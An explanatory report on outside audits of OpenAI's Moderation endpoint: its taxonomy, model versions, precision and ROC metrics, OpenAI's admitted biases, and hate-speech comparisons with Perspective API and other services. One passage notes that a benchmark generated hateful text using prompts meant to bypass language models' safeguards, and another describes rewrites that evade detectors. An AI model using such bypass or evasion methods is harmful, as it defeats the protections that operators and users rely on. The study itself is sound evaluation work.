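# Independent Evaluations of OpenAI's Moderation Endpoint: Accuracy and Bias

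## What is the Moderation endpoint, and how is such a classifier tested?

OpenAI's Moderation endpoint is a free web service that estimates whether text or an image contains harmful content, such as hate, threats, sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. A developer's program sends the content to the service and gets back a verdict and a set of scores. Companies use it as a filter. For example, the operator of a chatbot or comment section can check each message and then block it, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. The software behind such a service is a classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories.

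OpenAI opened the endpoint on 10 August 2022. At first it was free for checking text from OpenAI's own models, and other traffic was not yet supported. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes these terms and gives Inworld, which makes AI-based virtual characters, as an example of a customer. By 2024, OpenAI was offering the service free to all developers. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) names the writing assistant Grammarly and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as users, and also mentions social media platforms.

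Outsiders can learn how well the endpoint works only by sending it inputs and studying the outputs, because OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers and describes the training data only broadly. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists public web material, data from partners and users, and synthetic examples. The model's page, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, lists a limit of 5,000 requests a day on the free tier, so a test on 50,000 comments would take ten days at one comment per request.

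### What one call returns

The Moderation endpoint's response includes a field named "flagged", which is true if the model classifies the input as potentially harmful. A second field gives a yes or no for each of 13 categories of harm, and a third gives each category a score between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more confidence. Another field shows whether a score applies to the text, the image or both. In an example from OpenAI's current guide for developers, a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8.

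According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers have also been able, since 4 June 2026, to request these scores for both the prompt and the chatbot's reply along with the reply itself. The chatbot still writes its reply, and the developer's program has to decide whether to show it. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

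The list of categories with their definitions is the endpoint's taxonomy. In shortened form it runs:

| Category | What it covers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Text |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Text |
| hate | Hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste | Text |
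| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm towards the group | Text |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as how to shoplift | Text |
| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | Text |
| self-harm | Promotion or depiction of suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Text, images |
| self-harm/intent | Speakers who say that they are harming themselves or intend to | Text, images |
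| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | Text, images |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promotion of sexual services; sex education is exempt | Text, images |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Text |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Text, images |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Text, images |

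The model returns a score of 0 in the seven text-only categories when it receives an image without text. Hate is one of these categories, so a hateful meme sent only as an image gets a hate score of 0.

The line between hate and harassment depends on the target. Hateful content about chess players, OpenAI's own example, is harassment because they are not a protected group. By the same rule, abuse of a political party or a profession is also harassment. Some hate speech datasets draw the line elsewhere, so a researcher who checks only the hate flag may count a post as missed even though the endpoint flagged it as harassment. Checking the overall flag avoids that problem, but it also counts posts flagged only for violence or sexual content as detected hate.

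The taxonomy also has to work without much context. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the labelling rules behind the first version. The rules counted "I will kill you" as violence, although they note that the same words may be acceptable in fiction. Neutral statements about a group were acceptable, and so were hateful statements quoted in order to comment on them.

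### Which model is behind it

Before the endpoint, OpenAI offered a free content filter for its language model GPT-3. The filter labeled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe and, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does the content filter work?*, erred on the side of caution. The endpoint, released in August 2022, sorted text by type of harm instead. Markov and colleagues had designed eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus a severe subcategory for each of the first three. The endpoint launched with seven because harassment was not ready. The last text-only model, text-moderation-007, had 11 categories.

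On 26 September 2024 OpenAI released omni-moderation, which is based on GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images. It supports images in six categories and adds the two "illicit" categories. OpenAI reported that it is more accurate, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI also changed the scores, which now estimate the probability that the content violates the relevant policy.

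OpenAI has shut down its text-only moderation models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a notice on 28 April 2025 and a shutdown on 27 October 2025 for text-moderation-007, text-moderation-stable and text-moderation-latest. The technical reference, OpenAI's *Moderations*, still lists the last two as options, but these appear to be outdated entries.

No general successor to omni-moderation seems to have appeared. The model's page lists a single dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and OpenAI's developer document of 2 June 2026 still describes that version. The changelog shows nothing newer up to early November 2026. Omni-moderation was not on OpenAI's list of planned retirements that month, although GPT-4o itself was, with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. OpenAI did introduce a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026. It provides this free to vetted organisations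 only, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

Any audit from before late September 2024 therefore tested a text-only model, and nobody has been able to repeat it on the same system since October 2025. Both generations of the model were running during the 13 months in between, so if a study is from that period, you can't tell from its date which one it tested.

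Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that researchers reach the endpoint through one name, omni-moderation-latest, even though the model behind it may change. This is a little too harsh, because OpenAI also offers a dated name that researchers can use. But the worry has a basis, since OpenAI says that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. A dated name also works only as long as OpenAI keeps the model running, as was the case with text-moderation-007, a fixed version identified by a number instead of a date.

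### Perspective API and guard models

Researchers usually compare the endpoint with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Since 2017, Perspective has scored comments for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion. It also scores severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. No comparison between the two services is exact, because their categories differ. A comment can be rude without being hateful, so the closest match to OpenAI's hate category is Perspective's identity attack score, not its better-known toxicity score. Perspective has no equivalent of OpenAI's self-harm or illicit advice categories.

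Perspective's history also shows the risk of relying on closed services. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users fixed versions. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when Pozzobon and colleagues later rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring will be impossible once the service closes after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help to users who have to move. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so later studies can still compare the endpoint with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones.

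Guard models, the endpoint's more recent competitors, are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a chatbot's reply is unsafe. Examples are Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Developers can download many of them and keep a fixed copy, which OpenAI's endpoint does not allow. Some also accept a definition of harm as input. OpenAI's own gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy together with the content and returns a decision with its reasoning, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. A developer can then change the rules without training a new model, whereas OpenAI sets the endpoint's 13 categories. Using a written policy this way is slower, so it suits cases where accuracy matters more than a quick answer. Hartmann and colleagues add that whoever writes the prompt now defines harm, and that people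 track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions. Two studies of the same guard model may therefore have tested different rules.

### Measuring the errors

A typical test starts with texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. The researcher sends each text to the endpoint and compares the result with the label. The result can be OpenAI's own flag, or the researcher can choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

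A classifier can miss harmful items (under-flagging) or flag harmless ones (over-flagging). The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, so it equals 100% minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful, depends heavily on how common harmful text is. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts, or about 400 in a million. Given a million such prompts, a hypothetical classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 320 of those 400. It would also wrongly flag nearly 10,000 of the other 999,600, so its precision would be about 3%. On a test set of 1,000 texts, half of them harmful,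 the same classifier would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 5, for a precision of about 99%.

| | A million prompts, 0.04% harmful | 1,000 test texts, half harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 320 | 400 |
| Harmful items missed | 80 | 100 |
| Harmless items flagged | 9,996 | 5 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 3.1% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 89.5% |

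Nothing about the classifier has changed between the two columns. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful items, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For even half of the flags in the first column to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%, or roughly one false flag per 3,100 harmless prompts. Threats based on hate were rarer still in OpenAI's sample, at 0.017% of prompts. For these, the classifier with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 1.3%.

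The last row of the table shows why accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is a poor measure here. A program that never flags anything would classify 99.96% of those million prompts correctly, which is a higher accuracy than that of the classifier that finds 320 cases of self-harm. Many studies instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 ignores the harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves alone, but it still depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items because precision does. It is 0.06 in the first column and 0.88 in the second.

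Other measures don't require a threshold. ROC AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, five are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ROC AUC is also the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Making harmful items rarer does not in itself change the ROC AUC.

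AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it changes with the share of harmful items in the dataset. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to that share, which is 0.5 on the balanced test set and 0.0004 on the million prompts. An AUPRC of 0.6 would be weak on the first and remarkable on the second, so figures from different datasets are hard to compare.

A classifier can also rank texts well but flag them badly. If every harmful text scored 0.02 and every harmless one 0.01, the ROC AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. One study can therefore report a high ROC AUC for a model while another, counting flags, finds that the same model misses most harmful texts.

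Omni-moderation's calibrated scores only partly ease this problem. Calibration means that about 30% of texts that score 0.3 should violate the policy. But scores calibrated for one mix of content can be wrong for another. Where harm is much rarer, fewer than 30% of the texts with that score will normally be harmful. Perspective has the same problem to a greater degree, because Jigsaw adjusted its scores to a dataset that was half toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

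Results also depend on the kind of text tested. Markov and colleagues observed that prompts sent to OpenAI's systems were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, many of which come from Wikipedia and Twitter, and that models trained on the public data did badly on those prompts. This difference probably affects audits too, since a test on tweets may be a poor guide to how the endpoint handles a long conversation with a chatbot.

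## What accuracy did OpenAI report, and what weaknesses did it admit?

OpenAI has published accuracy figures by category for two generations of the Moderation endpoint. Markov and colleagues, who built the original model at OpenAI, reported the first set in a 2022 technical paper. OpenAI published the second set, for omni-moderation, in a June 2026 developer document. Both sets use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The paper is much more detailed than the developer document because it also explains how the team trained the model and describes the mistakes they found in it.

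### How OpenAI built the classifier

Markov and colleagues built the original classifier from a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text. They replaced the model's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks called heads, one for each category of harm. Each head takes the model's internal representation of the text and returns one number. A single network with eight outputs had worked less well because the categories interfered with one another.

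Finding enough harmful text to learn from was harder. In a random sample of the text that customers sent, only 3.4% of items broke any rule and 0.48% contained violence. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large batch of customer text, and the team drew some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the items chosen this way were harmful, and 9.9% contained violence.

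OpenAI used GPT-3 to write artificial examples where real ones were scarce. In one case, it prompted GPT-3 for a teenager's forum post about self-harm that avoided the phrase "self-harm". But the moderation model got worse when the team added automatically labelled synthetic texts amounting to twice its existing training data.

Real traffic made the largest difference. The team trained experimental models on three growing sets of data and tested each on production text:

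| Training data | Hate (AUPRC) | Self-harm (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 |

OpenAI does not present these figures as the endpoint's accuracy. Its main results come from public data because it could not share a test set of customers' text for privacy and legal reasons.

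### The public test set

OpenAI's test set contains 1,680 texts, some generated by models and the rest taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 522 of them as unsafe and 1,158 as safe. The copy on Hugging Face, *openai moderation api evaluation*, has eight columns of labels, one for each category in the 2022 taxonomy, and some cells are blank. *ShieldGemma* (2024) points out that the web texts resemble neither a user's prompt nor a chatbot's reply.

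Harmful texts make up 31% of this public set, about nine times their share of production traffic. Such a difference distorts precision-recall results even when the data come from the same source, according to *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020). For example, a classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall on the public set has a false positive rate of about 9%. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same on traffic that is 3.4% harmful, its precision would fall to about 24%.

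Neither document gives the precision, recall or false positive rate of OpenAI's own flags. A developer who relies on the "flagged" field can't tell from the AUPRC figures how often that field is wrong.

### How it compared with Perspective API

Markov and colleagues compared their model with Perspective on the public test set and four outside datasets: comments Jigsaw released for a toxicity competition, tweets from the TweetEval benchmark, posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and Reddit posts. In the table, ≈ marks a score based on an approximate match between categories.

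| Test data | Label | OpenAI's 2022 model | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set | Sexual | 0.970 | ≈0.871 |
| | Hate | 0.797 | 0.691 |
| | Violence | 0.737 | 0.520 |
| | Harassment | 0.619 | ≈0.390 |
| Jigsaw | Identity hate | 0.689 | 0.664 |
| | Insult | 0.855 | 0.881 |
| | Obscene | ≈0.835 | 0.950 |
| | Threat | ≈0.614 | 0.749 |
| | Toxic | ≈0.930 | 0.977 |
| TweetEval | Hate | 0.647 | 0.596 |
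| | Offensive | ≈0.702 | ≈0.792 |
| Stormfront | Hate | 0.905 | 0.875 |
| Reddit | Sexual | ≈0.942 | ≈0.896 |

OpenAI's model did better in every comparison on OpenAI's test set but worse in four of the five on Jigsaw's. This did not surprise the team, since each system did best on data labelled by its own taxonomy. They took the result as proof of how much it matters that a model's taxonomy matches the one used to label the test data. OpenAI's model did worse on Jigsaw's labels even though its training data included about half of Jigsaw's dataset. The test comments came from the other half.

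A later test shows the same pattern. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced the guard model of that name, reports that the model scored an AUPRC of 0.945 on its creators' prompts, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's endpoint, which was then a text-only model with 11 categories. On OpenAI's test set, the endpoint scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, 0.856 to 0.847.

However, taxonomy doesn't explain all of the model's advantage over Perspective. OpenAI's model beat Perspective on all four labels for hate, including Jigsaw's, and the team hadn't trained it on TweetEval or Stormfront. This is the paper's best evidence for an advantage on hate speech, though some of the gaps are small. The Stormfront test had only 478 posts, and the paper gives no margins of error, so a gap of 0.03 there may be partly due to chance. Outside researchers have since made their own comparisons with Perspective.

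The comparisons based on approximate matches are less reliable. For sexual content, the team used the highest of Perspective's scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation, so a comment that only contained swearing could count as a false alarm by Perspective. The comparison on Jigsaw's "obscene" label put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage, because the team used its sexual score as a substitute for an obscenity score. The Reddit labels were also rough, because they depended on which forum a post came from.

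*Llama Guard* criticises this kind of matching because some categories have no counterpart, others leave room for subjective choices, and two policies can apply different standards under the same category name. It instead took each service's highest score in any category and tested only whether the service recognised the text as harmful. This avoids matching categories, but it counts a classifier as correct even when it flags a harmful text for the wrong reason.

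### Did the 2024 model do better?

The figures in OpenAI's 2026 document are older than its date suggests. The company ran the tests for omni-moderation's release in September 2024, and the document says that they cover no later datasets or models. Eight categories also appear in the 2022 paper:

| Category | 2022 model | Omni-moderation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 | −0.020 |
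| Sexual/minors | 0.764 | 0.872 | +0.108 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 | −0.007 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 | −0.016 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 | +0.138 |
| Violence/graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 | +0.216 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 | +0.213 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 | +0.034 |

If we take OpenAI's reported results at face value, the newer model is much better at detecting violence and harassment but no better at detecting hate. The harassment gain is plausible, since that category was not ready when the endpoint launched. The hate result is more awkward for OpenAI, because outside researchers test hate speech most often.

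But the two columns may not rest on the same labels. The 2026 document also gives scores for five categories that the 2022 taxonomy lacked:

| New category | Omni-moderation |
|---|---|
| Illicit | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | 0.725 |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |

Nobody could calculate these figures from the public test set, which has no labels for them, yet the document links to that set's repository as the source of its test data. A record of the repository, OpenAI's *moderation-api-release* (2022), shows no change to its main version between August 2022 and January 2025. OpenAI must therefore have added labels to the old texts or used other texts as well, and it does not say which. If it also revised the labels for the eight shared categories, part of the change in the first table comes from the labels rather than the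 model.

OpenAI's rules have changed since 2022. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reused the old test set for OpenAI's newer policy-reading models, and OpenAI had to adapt one policy to allow for later changes. Those models and the others in the test reached F1 scores of about 79% to 83%. The test did not include the endpoint, so the report can't be used to check omni-moderation's figures.

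The 2026 document also names Perspective as its baseline and lists the same outside datasets as the 2022 paper, but it reports no results for Perspective and no separate results for those datasets. Readers therefore can't tell whether omni-moderation still beats Perspective on Stormfront posts or has caught up with it on Jigsaw's comments.

### The weaknesses OpenAI admitted

At launch, OpenAI described its classifier as quick, accurate and robust across many applications. In the technical paper, however, Markov and colleagues reported that earlier versions had classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and that the current one might still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her". They blamed social bias in the internet training data. They also cautioned that such classifiers can produce disproportionate false positives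 when people discuss groups often targeted by hate.

Some errors arose because the model had learned to treat text that often appeared alongside hate as a sign of hate. It could classify "all immigrants." as hateful, and 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were labelled harmful. A "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful examples were short tweets.

To see which words the model relied on, the team removed words from training examples one by one for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or above. The average length fell from 722 characters to 16. The team judged that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, which reassured them that the model usually picked out the right feature. But two or three words were often enough to produce a high score, which is a reason to test the model on hateful text without obvious keywords and on harmless text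 that contains them. The exercise also showed that the model handled misspellings and spaced-out letters badly.

The main remedy for bias was a set of sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which counted as hateful when the subject was a demographic group and safe when it was an object such as "black blanket". The templates were meant to teach the model to look for the combination of a negative word and a group's name, since neither is enough for hate on its own. In the training experiment above, the 69,000 synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The team reported that the examples reduced the bias "to some degree" without eliminating it.

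That improvement is weak evidence of fairness, because the overall AUPRC for hate can rise while one group still gets more false flags than another. The gain was also inconsistent. When the team used a training method that pushes the model to represent public and production text similarly, adding the same synthetic data lowered the hate score slightly, from 0.491 to 0.476.

In the paper's examples of the templates, every sentence about a group is hateful and every safe sentence is about an object. A model could fit those examples by treating the group's name as the sign of hate, which is the original mistake. Harmless sentences about groups would have to come from elsewhere in the training data.

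OpenAI also admitted that it had not rigorously evaluated the model on languages other than English or optimised it for them. Only about 5% of the training samples were not in English. OpenAI later reported large gains for omni-moderation in a test of 40 languages.

Much of the data came from a US-centred context, and the team designed the taxonomy's categories to fit it. One subcategory of sexual content, for depictions of illegal acts, roughly followed US law. The labels also reflected the annotators' own judgments. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that a majority vote among annotators can override the views of marginalised groups, and that the resulting system may make decisions about those groups.

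OpenAI's 2026 document adds little to this account. It says the model may still be biased towards certain demographic attributes, describes the same templates, and repeats the rise from 0.417 to 0.551, which it attributes to an earlier version. It gives no error rates for any social group or individual language. Its only figures on bias therefore come from a 2022 experiment on a model that OpenAI no longer serves.

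## How well does it detect hate speech, compared with Perspective and other commercial services?

In most independent tests, the endpoint detects hate speech slightly better than Perspective. However, which service does better depends on the kind of text, and both make many mistakes on some kinds. The broadest comparison, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), sent more than five million queries to five commercial services: OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API.

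The first of the audit's three experiments, described here, measured errors on texts that already had labels. The other two swapped the group named in a sentence and traced which words led to mistakes.

### Five services, four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues chose datasets that contain different kinds of hate:

- ToxiGen has about 7,800 statements, many of them written by a language model. Most of the hate is implicit. One example ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a slur.
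- Civil Comments has 50,000 comments written by people. They average 48 words, and the abuse is mostly explicit.
- HateXplain has short, explicit posts from social media, about 19 words long on average.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has about 33,000 real texts, with a focus on stereotypes and implied insults.

For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the team kept only texts on which all the annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases, so the services would probably do worse on an unfiltered sample of posts.

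The team ran the experiment between 3 March and 15 April 2024 and repeated it in June and July, with consistent results. Omni-moderation came out that September, so they tested a text-only model. The paper lists this model as text-moderation-001, but the 11 endpoint categories it lists include harassment, which the launch model lacked, so the team probably used a later text-only version.

Because the services use different categories, the team had to decide what counted as detecting hate. For each dataset, they picked the categories from each service that best fitted the labels and took the highest score among them. A service therefore got credit for recognising a hateful post as harassment or a threat.

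This method may have been unfair to Google. Google's list of categories includes "Religion & belief" and "Health", which are topics rather than kinds of abuse. If these counted towards the highest score, a neutral sentence about Judaism could be classified as hateful. That might explain why Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, even though half of the 400 were harmless.

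The results for the three strongest services were:

| Dataset | Service | ROC AUC | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | OpenAI | 87.2% | 70.3% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| | Perspective | 82.9% | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| | Amazon | 79.2% | 70.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Civil Comments | OpenAI | 86.9% | 78.6% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| | Perspective | 97.2% | 87.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
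| | Amazon | 97.4% | 92.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| HateXplain | OpenAI | 87.3% | 78.0% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| | Perspective | 70.2% | 70.6% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| | Amazon | 75.1% | 70.2% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| SBIC | OpenAI | 81.1% | 67.4% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| | Perspective | 73.9% | 60.1% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| | Amazon | 72.7% | 80.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |

OpenAI's ROC AUC was the highest of all five services on ToxiGen, HateXplain and SBIC. It also varied least across the datasets, from 81% to 87%, while Perspective's ranged from 70% to 97%. Google and Microsoft had lower ROC AUCs than OpenAI on every dataset, and Google's 52% on HateXplain was close to random guessing.

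OpenAI's model had lower false positive and false negative rates than Perspective on HateXplain and SBIC, but higher rates of both on Civil Comments. The comparison is less clear on ToxiGen, where Perspective rarely flagged harmless sentences but missed three quarters of the hateful ones.

### Why the errors differ

OpenAI's model missed more than half of the hateful texts in SBIC but wrongly flagged only 9% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, it missed 9% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless ones. All five services had more false alarms than misses on HateXplain, and all but Google had more misses than false alarms on ToxiGen and SBIC.

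This is probably because the services rely heavily on individual words. Implicit hate often contains no slur, threat or swear word, so it scores low. Crude posts that attack nobody still score high because they contain many such words. Hartmann and colleagues also found that naming a group raises the score.

The team describes false alarms as a problem of explicit datasets in general, but Civil Comments is also explicit, and Perspective wrongly flagged only 3.3% of its harmless comments. The high rates on HateXplain may have more to do with its short posts in rough language, which give a classifier little other context. Some of the false alarms may also be labelling mistakes. The team reread a sample of OpenAI's false alarms from HateXplain and ToxiGen and judged about a tenth of them to be hateful.

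A false positive rate of 41% would make the flags nearly useless on many sites. If 1 post in 20 on a forum were hateful and the endpoint made errors at the HateXplain rates, it would catch 91% of the hateful posts, but only about 10% of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

Implicit hate is also hard for newer systems. For *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used a language model to recast 4,745 hateful posts as arguments without slurs or threats. They also made two harder versions of each argument, one that refers to the group in code and one that hides the hostility behind disclaimers. They ran all the texts through 12 detectors, including guard models and recent general-purpose language models but not OpenAI's endpoint.

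On average, the detectors caught 77% of the original posts, 44% of the arguments, 33% of the coded versions and 21% of the versions with disclaimers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 92% on the originals to 50% on the versions with disclaimers. Part of this drop is probably due to flawed test examples, because human reviewers accepted only 64% of a sample of the disclaimer versions as valid examples of hate. The test also contained no harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

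### Errors in the published figures

One row of the audit's results can't be right. When half of a dataset is hateful, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen, 1.2% and 75.4%, average 38.3%, which implies an accuracy of 61.7%. The paper reports 61.6%, and rounding can explain the difference. The rows for Amazon, Google and Microsoft also pass this check.

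OpenAI's row does not. Error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. At least one of the three figures must be wrong:

- If the miss rate is wrong, the other two figures imply that OpenAI's model missed 53.8% of the hateful sentences, slightly more than Amazon's.
- If the false positive rate is wrong, it should be 26.2%, far higher than Amazon's or Perspective's.
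- If the accuracy is wrong, OpenAI's model was about ten points more accurate than any other service.

Other figures in the paper don't settle the matter. The F1 score in the same row is 68.1%, but the two error rates would give at least 77%. However, the 33.2% miss rate appears again in the paper's analysis of individual words. OpenAI's lead in ROC AUC doesn't depend on any of these three figures, and even a miss rate of 53.8% would be well below Perspective's 75.4%.

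The HateXplain and SBIC rows also fail the check. The paper describes all four datasets as balanced, but the accuracy figures fit samples that were about 59% hateful for HateXplain and about 54% for SBIC. This imbalance changes accuracy by a few points at most for OpenAI and Perspective and doesn't affect the error rates. The paper also gives two sizes for the HateXplain sample, 14,000 and 50,000.

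Amazon's result on SBIC is odd too. Its accuracy was the best of the five at 80.1%, but its ROC AUC was only 72.7%. Both can be true only if, when a hateful and a harmless text fell on the same side of the threshold, Amazon gave the hateful one the higher score about a quarter of the time, which is worse than guessing. So it is hard to tell whether Amazon or OpenAI did better on this dataset.

### Were the thresholds in the wrong place?

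Hartmann and colleagues noticed that ROC AUC tended to be higher than accuracy. Because accuracy depends on the threshold and ROC AUC does not, they suggested that badly chosen thresholds were causing some of the errors.

This argument needs some care, because accuracy is usually lower than ROC AUC even at the best threshold. The scores of hateful and harmless texts overlap, and no threshold can separate texts that overlap. For a rough estimate of the normal gap, suppose that the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, with equal numbers of texts in each. If *A* is the ROC AUC and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

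best possible accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*) / √2).

| Service and dataset | ROC AUC | Estimated best accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective on ToxiGen | 82.9% | 75% | 61.6% |
| OpenAI on SBIC | 81.1% | 73% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI on Civil Comments | 86.9% | 79% | 78.6% |

On this estimate, the threshold lowered Perspective's result by about 13 points on ToxiGen and OpenAI's by about 6 on SBIC. It barely affected OpenAI's result on Civil Comments, so a better threshold would not have closed the gap with Perspective and Amazon there. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

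Perspective raised so few false alarms on ToxiGen that it could have used a much lower threshold and caught more hate speech. OpenAI's model also needed a lower threshold on SBIC, but it probably needed a higher one on HateXplain, so no single threshold would have suited both datasets.

The paper gives only one threshold, 0.5, in its analysis of individual words. If the team also used 0.5 in the first experiment, the error rates may differ from those of OpenAI's own flag, which may use a different threshold.

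### Did Perspective have an advantage on Civil Comments?

Hartmann and colleagues measured a ROC AUC of 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments, a dataset published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw reports 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues warn that data leakage, where a model has seen test examples or closely related ones in training, can inflate results.

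Leakage is a plausible explanation, but the audit doesn't prove it. Perspective could also have done well without having seen the comments, because the labels follow Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. In OpenAI's 2022 comparison, each system did best on data labelled according to its own taxonomy. Amazon's score is harder to interpret. It matched Perspective's on Civil Comments, and Amazon has no such obvious link to the dataset, but the comments are public, so Amazon may have trained on them.

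In either case, the Civil Comments result is weak evidence that Perspective detects hate better in general, but it suggests that Perspective suits a site whose comments and rules resemble Jigsaw's.

### Hate written by language models

Two further studies tested the endpoint on text written by language models, and the second used omni-moderation. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for positive, neutral and hostile texts about 34 groups, with and without prompts designed to bypass the models' safeguards. At least two people labelled each text. Removing refusals left 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

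OpenAI's older, text-only model had an F1 score of 0.852, compared with 0.821 for Perspective. Judging by its precision and recall, the OpenAI model missed about 10% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. TweetHate, a free, downloadable detector, scored slightly higher than both services, at 0.864.

The results varied greatly with the source of the text. OpenAI's F1 score was 0.905 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.658 on text from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 often used it to emphasize praise. The endpoint therefore seems to have mistaken harmless texts with rough language for hate speech, as it did on HateXplain.

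Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the test with the dated version omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so it is clear which model they examined. On the original texts they found:

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-moderation | 0.838 | 0.823 | 0.854 |
| OpenAI's older text model | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| Perspective | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.873 |
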